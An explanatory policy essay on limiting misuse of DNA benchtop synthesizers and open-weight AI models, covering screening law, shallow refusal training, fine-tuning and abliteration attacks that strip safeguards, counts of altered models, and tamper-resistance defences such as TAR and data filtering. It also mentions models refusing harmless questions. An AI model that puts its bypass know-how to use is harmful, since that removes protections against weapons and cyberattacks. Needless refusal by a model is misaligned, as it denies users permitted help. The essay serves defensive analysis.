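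The bill also tries to deal with divided orders. Suppliers would have to be able to send privacy-protected information about suspicious orders to a shared system that compares them. The bill says that the Secretary or an independent organisation "may" maintain this system, so it doesn't clearly oblige anyone to run it.

*AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the bill governs the sale of a benchtop machine but not what the owner later makes with it. This is probably too pessimistic, because the bill includes equipment makers among those who must "implement screening protocols", and the Secretary could read this as requiring machines that screen every job. The November policy states that requirement explicitly, but the bill does not, so a maker could argue that it has to screen only its own sales. Congress could settle this by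 adding one sentence. The bill also does not cover machines that laboratories already own.

A House bill, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since August 31, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass them early in the session that starts in January 2027. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, and FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) says that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since competitors that skip the checks can charge less.

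No EU-wide law currently requires screening. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making it compulsory as part of its Biotech Act. When RAND reported in 2026, governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating the scope and enforcement, so it isn't clear how the final law will treat synthesizers.

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. Its advice on benchtop machines largely repeats the 2023 American guidance, according to IFP, but adds references to British data-protection law and a British cybersecurity standard. Under the American guidance, makers should build in screening and measures against tampering, log what each machine makes, and track machines when they change hands.

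Export controls are older and legally binding, but they cover only machines designed to make DNA strands longer than 1,500 letters, and only when someone sends one abroad. The STX-200 falls far below that limit.

These rules may influence one another. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers, even without a treaty. A 2026 map of the industry, cited by RAND, lists about 1,000 DNA suppliers in 81 countries, of which only 69 are confirmed to screen. The practices of most of the others are unknown. Because the big companies do screen, the share of DNA that gets checked is probably much higher than the share of companies that screen. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out Sentinel Bio's goal that more than 80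 percent of companies selling DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers by 2030.

### Checking the buyer and the chemicals

Any control that relies on the synthesizer itself to block a sequence can fail if a skilled owner has enough time alone with the machine. Policy reports describe broad classes of possible weakness, such as hardware tampering, software changes, impersonation of an authorised user and falsified records. There seems to be no published test of how long any benchtop control would last against a determined owner. The history of game consoles suggests that good engineering could delay a break-in by years, but a single serious misuse of a synthesizer could be a disaster, whereas a console company can tolerate some piracy.

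It therefore makes sense to keep such an owner from getting the machine. This is impractical for printers and consoles, which shops sell to anyone by the million. But a company that sells a few dozen synthesizers a year at $200,000 or $300,000 each can find out who every buyer is, whether they have a real laboratory and what they plan to do, and it probably already visits them to install the machine.

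IFP suggests basic identity checks for everyone and stricter ones for customers who need to make sequences of concern. It suggests that these customers also have permission from a biosafety authority. SecureDNA's exemption tokens could carry such permissions, so the machine wouldn't repeatedly block a virologist from making an approved sequence. Avoiding these needless blocks would also reduce the number of honest users who want the control removed.

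Customer checks assess the buyer only at the time of sale. Staff change, companies go bankrupt, and laboratories sell old equipment, so a synthesizer could end up with someone the maker would have rejected as a customer. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, a 2026 report from Congress's auditors, warned of biosecurity risks when federal agencies donate or sell unneeded laboratory equipment.

A maker can refuse to supply chemicals for a synthesizer that has changed hands without notice, much as Microsoft can keep a modified Xbox off its network. The refusal has more effect on a synthesizer, because it can't make anything once the chemicals run out, while the Xbox owner can still play alone. The supplier could also look for signs of tampering without inspecting the machine, by comparing what a laboratory buys with the jobs the server has approved. If the laboratory bought enough for 500 runs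 and the server approved 50, somebody should ask about the rest.

This works best when the machine needs chemicals that only its maker sells, as the STX-200 does. American guidance already asks companies to check customers who buy such supplies. IFP would go further and record every transfer along the supply chain, as the United States does for prescription drugs. The older chemical method uses more widely available materials, which makes control harder, and a laboratory might build up a stock before anyone became suspicious. Researchers also reasonably object to depending on one company, which can raise its prices or stop making the supplies. A regulator that relies on this dependence for safety would have to accept some of these drawbacks, or approve several suppliers and require all of them to check their customers.

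## Refusal training in open-weight models

Unlike a DNA synthesizer, an open-weight model needs no further supplies from its maker once the user has downloaded it. Most of the download is the weights, the numbers that the model uses to calculate each word of its reply. The other files are much smaller and usually include a description of the model's structure, a table for converting text to numbers and back, documentation and a licence. Free software can run the model. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, so the full model needs far more memory than a home computer has. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop.

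### What refusal training changes

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The model learns facts and skills from this text, including some hazardous ones, and at this stage it will continue almost any text it is given. The developer then trains it to answer questions helpfully and decline harmful requests. One common method is to train the model to imitate example replies. Another is to have people or other AI models score its replies, then train it to make high-scoring replies more likely.

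Both methods teach the model which reply to give without deleting what it learned earlier. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain all the information needed to do so.

Some developers also publish the version from before refusal training, so an owner who wants a model that doesn't refuse may have nothing to remove. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) lists monthly downloads for both versions of several Meta models in September 2024. The earlier version of the small Llama 2 had about 881,000 downloads, and the version trained to chat had 627,000. For the newer Llama 3.1, the earlier version had about 504,000 and the trained version 3.9 million. Most people want a model that follows instructions, and the earlier versions are bad at that.

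### The layers around a hosted model

When a company runs a model on its own servers, refusal training is only one of several controls.

| Control | On the company's server | On the owner's computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | Shapes every reply | Still there until the owner changes the weights |
| Filters on requests and replies | The company runs them | Work only if the owner installs them |
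| Account and identity checks | The company decides who gets access | Gone |
| Usage monitoring | The company can notice repeated attempts | Gone |
| Suspension | The company can close an account | Gone |
| Correction and recall | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only owners who accept it |

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai protects GLM-5.3 with request screening, monitoring and refusal training, but critics say these safeguards are harder to enforce once people have downloaded the model. Of the three, only refusal training is in the weights.

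A company can recall a hosted model very quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* describes how the company switched it off days later, after a US government order. It stayed off until July 1. No such order could have switched off GLM-5.3 on other people's computers. Anthropic also invites security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards so it can repair the hosted model.

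Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result. The test also doesn't show that Claude's refusal training is better, because Claude is a hosted model and its filters may have blocked many of the attacks. CAISI, a US government testing body, examined the previous version in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" and judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

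### Classifiers and licences

Developers can publish *safety classifiers*, separate AI models that owners can run themselves to check whether a request or reply is harmful. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) names several that anyone can download, including Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

A company that builds a homework helper on an open-weight model doesn't want it to discuss explosives with children, so it will willingly run a second model as a classifier to prevent that. But the main model works just as well without the classifier, so an owner who doesn't want it can leave it out. This takes less effort than any of the bypasses in the earlier sections because the owner doesn't have to defeat any safeguard.

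Licence terms have the same weakness. Some open-weight licences forbid harmful uses, but to enforce this the developer would have to discover a violation, identify the person responsible and take them to court. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied web applications built on open-weight models without working safeguards. They found that at least 25.5 percent of the models behind these applications were used in ways that broke their licences. Other licences forbid almost nothing. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice.

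### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Refusal training is therefore often the only control left, and researchers have found that it can be superficial. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two small models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with their versions from before refusal training. On a standard set of 330 harmful requests, the trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and the trained Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

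The researchers then made the versions without refusal training begin each reply with a refusal phrase and continue from there. When replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of requests that Llama gave harmful answers to fell from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent, and Gemma's share fell from 85.4 percent to 1.0 percent. These models had never been trained to refuse, but they had learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Refusal training could therefore get most of its effect by changing the first few words of a reply.

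To check this, Qi and colleagues measured how much the trained and untrained versions differed at each point in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p*(*w*) × log(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)) over every possible next token *w* (a word or piece of a word), where *p*(*w*) is the probability the trained version gives that token and *q*(*w*) is the probability the untrained version gives it. The divergence is zero when the two versions agree exactly. In both models it was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so a trained model that got past its opening without refusing behaved a lot like the untrained one.

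Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training. Example replies written by people don't include ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. When the training scores the model's own replies instead, the model soon learns to open with a refusal, so it almost never produces a reply that goes wrong later and gets a low score for it.

Those were small models from 2023 and 2024, but the problem persists. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the effect of a standard training method still faded after the opening words of a reply. Presenting the training examples in stages suppressed unsafe words 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state indicates harmfulness more and more clearly as a harmful reply goes on, even though the words barely show it. If so,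 models often already detect the harm and only need to learn to act on it, which seems easier than teaching them to detect it.

Deeper refusals should help most against people who can only prompt the model. An owner can change the weights that produce those refusals, unless the developer has also found a way to make them resist alteration.

### Accidental erosion

Owners can weaken refusals without meaning to. Many people download an open-weight model to fine-tune it, for example on a company's customer-service records or a collection of legal documents. This data doesn't concern dangerous requests, but training on it changes the same weights that produce refusals.

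*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. A tool that scans training data for toxic material won't catch this, because the data contains none. According to the summary of earlier research in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the effect also depends on which examples the owner uses. Two companies could therefore fine-tune the same model for similar purposes and end up with different levels of safety.

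Shallow refusals are one likely cause, since a small change to how a model begins its replies could undo most of the training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) mentions two related explanations from other researchers, that refusal training is brittle in general and that models tend to resist it in favour of their original behaviour.

Testing a fine-tuned model only in English may not show whether it is still safe in other languages. *Lost in Refusal* notes that models are already less safe in languages with little training data, and that harmless fine-tuning shifts their safety by different amounts in different languages. A company could fine-tune a model in one language, see that it still refuses harmful requests in that language, and not realise that it now refuses far fewer in another.

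Adapting a model doesn't always erode its refusals, and any erosion may be slight. The 2024 toxicity study includes two versions of Llama 3.1 that other people had adapted, one for Chinese and one for German. The Chinese version produced toxic text in 5.5 percent of tests and the German version in 4.0 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for Meta's original. This is only indirect evidence about refusals, because producing toxic text is different from helping with a crime.

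Accidental erosion should be easier to reduce than deliberate removal because the owner, like the developer, wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests. A common repair is to mix some examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. A company will probably want to do this if it learns that its customer-service model has stopped refusing, but it may need to be told to check.

### How many altered models exist

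Owners can remove a model's refusals in as little as a few minutes, without specialist knowledge. Many who do this then share the modified model on Hugging Face, the main public website for AI models, where other people can download it as easily as the original.

The simplest way to count these models is by the labels that uploaders give them. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* found more than 6,000 in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, using a slightly wider set of labels. These counts miss any altered model whose uploader didn't label it.

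The most detailed count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords in several languages and collected everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. An AI model sorted the 17,727 results and kept 12,360 as relevant, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models and 8,164 were compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. The rest were training datasets and blends of several models. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, and 10a Labs didn't measure how often it was wrong.

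Lin and colleagues found a similar number, 11,598, by a different method. They started with about 1,200 models known to lack safeguards and traced their relationships to other models, such as which model was made from which and with what data. All 84 models in a random sample of the results lacked safeguards. But the total includes models that never had any, so it is not a count of altered models. The most downloaded, with over 19 million downloads, was an early model that the French company Mistral had published without refusal training.

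| Source | Period | Count | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPR | May 2026 | More than 6,000 | Relies on uploaders' labels |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Relies on uploaders' labels |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 | Two thirds are copies, and nobody checked the sorting |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 | Includes models that never refused |

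All four counts show thousands of such models, a small share of Hugging Face, which already hosted over 700,000 models in June 2024. The counts cover only that site and leave out models that people keep private.

According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original altered models a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after a packaged bypass became available. The number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. People who download the altered models don't need to use the bypass themselves.

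Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use these models. *What does abliteration actually cost*, a 2026 forum post, reports about 216,000 downloads for one popular altered version of Alibaba's Qwen. Some of those will be repeat downloads by automated systems. But one download can serve thousands of people through a website, and nobody counts the copies that people share elsewhere.

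10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend such models, and judged 25 percent of them to be explicitly malicious. The largest group, 37 percent, were general chatbots. The resulting damage is much harder to estimate. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. This is somewhat reassuring, but a month is a short time, and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

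### Why people want fewer refusals

Many people download these models for ordinary reasons. Security teams need to write attack code to test their own systems, and a model that refuses is useless for that. heise online reports that a start-up now sells models with the refusals removed, partly to such teams. NPR reports that police can use these models to simulate a terrorist attack. Novelists may want help writing about murder and abuse. Users of all kinds complain that models refuse harmless questions because of an alarming word.

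The developer of one packaged bypass also objects to refusal training on principle, telling NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI models may discuss, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". Someone can accept the first point and still worry about models altered to remove refusals. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that he worries less about the information than about how cheerfully some altered models encourage people who describe violent plans.

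A hosted service can remove safeguards for selected users and keep them for everyone else. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted. An open-weight developer can't do this after release, because security teams and criminals download the same file. Training the model to refuse more annoys honest users and gives them a reason to look for an altered version, which will usually have lost all its refusals.

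### What hosting platforms do

Hugging Face doesn't ban models for lacking refusals. Its content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but Stokel-Walker points out that somebody who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for any of those things. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, says that Hugging Face can also act case by case against models that don't clearly break a listed rule, and that Hugging Face doesn't define how it decides.

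Hugging Face mostly relies on users to report problems, according to Lin and colleagues. Uploaders can also mark a model "not for all audiences", which shows visitors a warning they can click through. Only 16.52 percent of the models they counted had this mark. *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent, including people's consent to what they see. A warning suits that purpose well because it protects people who don't want to come across explicit material, but it doesn't stop someone who wants help with a cyberattack.

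In early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. Other altered models from the same uploader and similar ones from other people stayed up, and the company didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had treated them differently. The advertising may have been the reason, in which case uploaders can comply by changing only the description.

Removing an original does little once others have copied it, and 10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 repackaged copies per original. Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies, so a platform that wanted to reduce the supply would achieve more by acting against those accounts. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that further copies of its files remain.

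Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. This is a good argument for stricter platforms, since many people who would download a ready-made file wouldn't make one, but it holds only if other platforms are strict too. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image-generating models, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had found some of them on Hugging Face.

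## Attempts to make open-weight safeguards resist modification

A platform can delete an altered model only after someone has bypassed its safeguards. Some researchers are trying to prevent the bypass by building models whose safeguards survive alteration. They can't stop owners from changing the weights, so they aim only for a model that still lacks the hazardous ability after a stated amount of tampering and remains useful to people who never tamper with it.

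Tamper resistance alone is easy to achieve. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could make a model strongly tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with random noise, which would also make it useless. Any test of a defence therefore has to measure both the model's hazardous ability after an attack and its general ability.

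### Why a claim needs a tampering budget

An owner with enough money can bypass any safeguard in the weights by training a new model from scratch. A claim that a model resists tampering therefore means little without a stated limit on the tampering. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares this to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer can work out how often a guard needs to check it.

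Let θ be the released weights and *a*(θ) the weights after an attack *a*. The developer specifies a set of attacks, *A*, that fit the budget, and claims that the hazardous ability of *a*(θ) stays low for every *a* in *A*. This claim is demanding because it must hold for every attack in the set, and an owner can try many and keep the best result.

A complete account of an attacker's budget would include computing power, training data, tools and number of attempts. Researchers often report only the number of training steps. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Batches vary in size, so 1,000 steps in one study can involve much more training than 1,000 steps in another.

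Tamirisa and colleagues considered attackers who fine-tune a model for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They assumed that no attacker would spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since anyone with that much money could build their own model without safeguards.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, whereas refusal training leaves it in place. The developer collects a "forget set" of text on the hazardous subject and a "retain set" of text on other subjects. The developer then trains the model further so that it does badly on the forget set but keeps its performance on the retain set. Some methods do this by pushing the model's internal activity towards random noise when it processes hazardous text.

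The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions require expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous. Random guessing scores 25 percent.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested an unlearning method called RMU on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The original model answered 70.5 percent of the biology questions correctly, and RMU reduced this to 31.2 percent. The team then ran 28 fine-tuning attacks, which raised the model's score to 57.7 percent on average.

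Most of the knowledge was probably still in the model, although the attacks used text on related subjects and could have taught it some of this from scratch. With another unlearning method, LLMU, one attack brought the model's error on hazardous text most of the way back down in under 20 training steps, which is very little training for learning a field of biology.

### Training against simulated attackers

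Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), has the developer attack the model during training and adjust it until the attacks stop working. It starts from a model that has already been through some form of unlearning, then looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ × E[*R*(*a*(θ))] + λ₂ × *K*(θ)

*R* measures how much hazardous ability the model has after an attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. *K* measures how much general ability the model has lost before any attack. The two λs set how much each goal counts.

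The objective is nested because *R* depends on the outcome of another training process. For each adjustment to the original weights, the developer copies the model, attacks the copy for 64 steps and measures how much hazardous ability it regains. The developer then changes the original so that similar attacks recover less of that ability. Tamirisa and colleagues did this 750 times.

TAR treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights, *a*(θ) = θ + δ, because calculating exactly how a change to the original model would carry through an attacker's 64 steps is impractical. It finds the change that would most reduce the attacked copy's hazardous ability and makes the same change to the original.

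The choice of *R* mattered a lot. An earlier approach maximized the attacker's error, but the error rose sharply during the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. TAR instead maximizes the attacked model's uncertainty about the next word of a hazardous text. With this target, the simulated attacks eventually failed from beginning to end.

| Share of WMDP questions answered correctly | Original model | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
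| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 70.5% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.6% | 29.2% | 27.6% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 39.9% | 26.3% | 29.5% |

With TAR, the model's average score after the 28 attacks stayed close to what guessing would give in all three subjects. TAR also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 10 to 12 percentage points, even with the related subjects left out.

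The averages do not show that TAR failed against the two attacks that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a popular, inexpensive method that trains only a small number of weights. An attacker would choose one of those two, so TAR's performance against the other 26 would offer little protection.

TAR did much less for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, a model with ordinary refusal training complied with 72.5 percent of harmful requests, and the TAR version complied with roughly 62 to 64 percent. Making one narrow subject hard to relearn is probably easier than preserving refusals, because a harmful answer often uses the same abilities that make the model useful.

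### What happened when others repeated the tests

Xiangyu Qi, who also led the study of shallow refusals, and colleagues at Princeton and Google retested TAR and a related defence called RepNoise. They used the published models, the original code and the same attacks. The main difference was that they shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times.

TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks on the biology model failed completely and that the third reached about 45 percent on the biology questions. In the new runs, each of the three attacks got above 60 percent at least once, close to the original model's score. Similarly, in its worst runs under some attacks, the RepNoise model was almost as harmful as the unprotected model.

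The developers' reported scores all fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found, so the original tests were accurate but included too few runs. Attackers can retry after a failure, and an attack that works only one time in five has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

Small changes to the training software and schedule made the attacks succeed more reliably. Even without tampering, the first published version of TAR went from scoring about 25 percent on the biology questions to more than 45 percent when Qi and colleagues put them in the model's standard chat format. TAR's developers had meanwhile found a mistake in their training data and released a second version, which didn't have this problem but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

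| Test | Original model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

TAR's developers had measured the biology model's general ability only with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A model can do reasonably well on MMLU without being able to write a coherent answer, so they missed most of the damage. The last row shows that the biology safeguard also weakened the model's ordinary refusals.

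Qi and colleagues say these defences may still make modification harder for some attackers and could improve. They add that a defence that only protects against accidental damage could still be useful, as long as its developers state that limit.

### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, first published in February 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested many models and defences under the same conditions. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result, as a determined attacker would.

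Each answer to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing it was. An attack counted as successful only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a harder version of MMLU. Without this rule, some of the attacks counted as successful produced models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to be much help. One model's score on that test fell from 59 to 18 percent.

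At least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on every model, including the five with published defences. Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests, where one attack raised the score to 0.93 on a Llama model with 70 billion weights and to 0.83 on the version with 8 billion.

TAR had the best worst-case result of the five defended models, about 0.76 versus 0.88 for the same model without a defence. But TAR had reduced the model's general ability even before any attack, lowering its score on the knowledge test from 45 percent to about 18. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

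Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. One of them, Self-Degraded Defense (SDD), is meant to make a model lose general ability when somebody fine-tunes it for harm. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that an attacker who undoes this training also damages the model's ability to follow instructions. The idea is appealing because the safeguard doesn't have to survive as long as the attacker ends up with a bad model. In TamperBench, SDD made almost no difference on two of the three models. Their average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended versions, even though only attacks that preserved general ability counted.

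Another defence, ReFAT, trains a model to keep refusing under simulated *abliteration*, a common class of bypass that suppresses refusals without training the model on new examples. TamperBench's results show that a model trained this way can still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. They don't show whether ReFAT resists abliteration itself, because the benchmark's nine attacks don't include it.

A defence can also survive an attack that takes a lot of compute but fail against one that takes less. TAR withstood some long fine-tuning attacks but not parameter-efficient ones, which need less compute. When questions were put in a different format, models protected with its first version still revealed much of the knowledge they had supposedly lost. Developers therefore need to test each defence against every class of attack that users might try, including those that require no training.

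Some defences did better when the researchers adjusted them for a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with 2 percent harmful examples. One of them, Booster, reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer emails without noticing that a few are abusive. The same defences failed against the full-strength attack.

Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found a similar gap between developers' claims and outside tests. Developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers ran the attacks, the best defence withstood several hundred.

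### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these defences start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. Data filtering removes that material from the training data, so an owner who wants the model to have that knowledge has to add it through further training. TamperBench covers only defences based on refusals, so the poor results it reports don't apply to filtering.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text about hazardous biology. Each model processed 550 billion tokens.

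The filter had two stages. A simple program first searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. A small AI classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

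O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct the standard WMDP biology test, because someone who always chooses the longest answer gets 46 percent without knowing any biology. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others. The flaw in the standard test makes the earlier results harder to interpret, since a score of 45 percent might partly reflect good guessing.

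The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second test. On the multiple-choice test, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, so filtering seems to harm those abilities much less than TAR does.

It is less clear how much the filtering affects biologists. O'Brien and colleagues used school and college questions to check whether the models had kept useful biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the hazardous material. A strict filter would probably do the most damage in these subjects, so a vaccine researcher might find the filtered model much less useful even though it does well on the study's tests.

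### How much tampering the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. They fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier defences.

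Filtering also survived fine-tuning that wasn't meant to undo it. Training the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't raise their scores on hazardous biology. The same training quickly eroded *circuit breaking*, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous material. This makes sense, because training on harmless text can bring back suppressed knowledge but can't teach a model facts that the text doesn't contain.

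The biggest gap is that filtered models can still use the missing information when somebody supplies it. They answered well on 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers when each question came with the relevant summary. An owner could get a similar effect by connecting the model to a search engine, without changing any weights.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if a person can find the same information with a search engine. This is a good reply when somebody wants a single fact, but it is weaker when a model can read fifty technical papers, work out which parts matter and explain them to a beginner. The models in the study were far too small to test that case.

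Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied summaries. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information. They also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping to make the true version harder to learn. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

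The same gap could be useful in a hosted model, because the company could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted researchers.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering out hacking content instead of biology content for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion weights, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot launched the model in October 2026 and published the weights in early November.

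Moonshot noticed that a model it was developing was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage, where the model learns by trial and error. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It also trained a version with the security data left in for comparison.

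The company tested both on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model had three attempts to produce a working attack on each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
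| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score over K3 by about 57 points without filtering and about 48 with it, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. The rest presumably came from the model getting better at programming and long tasks in general.

The failure rate did double, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which could matter in an attack that needs several tasks to succeed in a row. If an attack required five such tasks and each succeeded independently, the chance of completing all five would fall from 61 to 35 percent. But a patient attacker could retry the failed tasks.

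*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower goal than making the model harmless. The company also argued that open models help defenders inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Maier reports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

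Outside tests broadly fit that claim. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the model's results on three new *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the model the first open-weight one to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model completed the hardest range. Moonshot can therefore say it didn't advance the frontier, but it made roughly the June frontier available to anyone with enough hardware.

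K3.1 Pro also isn't a clean test of filtering. The Kimi launch post describes it as K3 with much more training after the initial stage, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data from the beginning. There seems to be no public test of how much fine-tuning would restore the ability that Moonshot's cuts removed.

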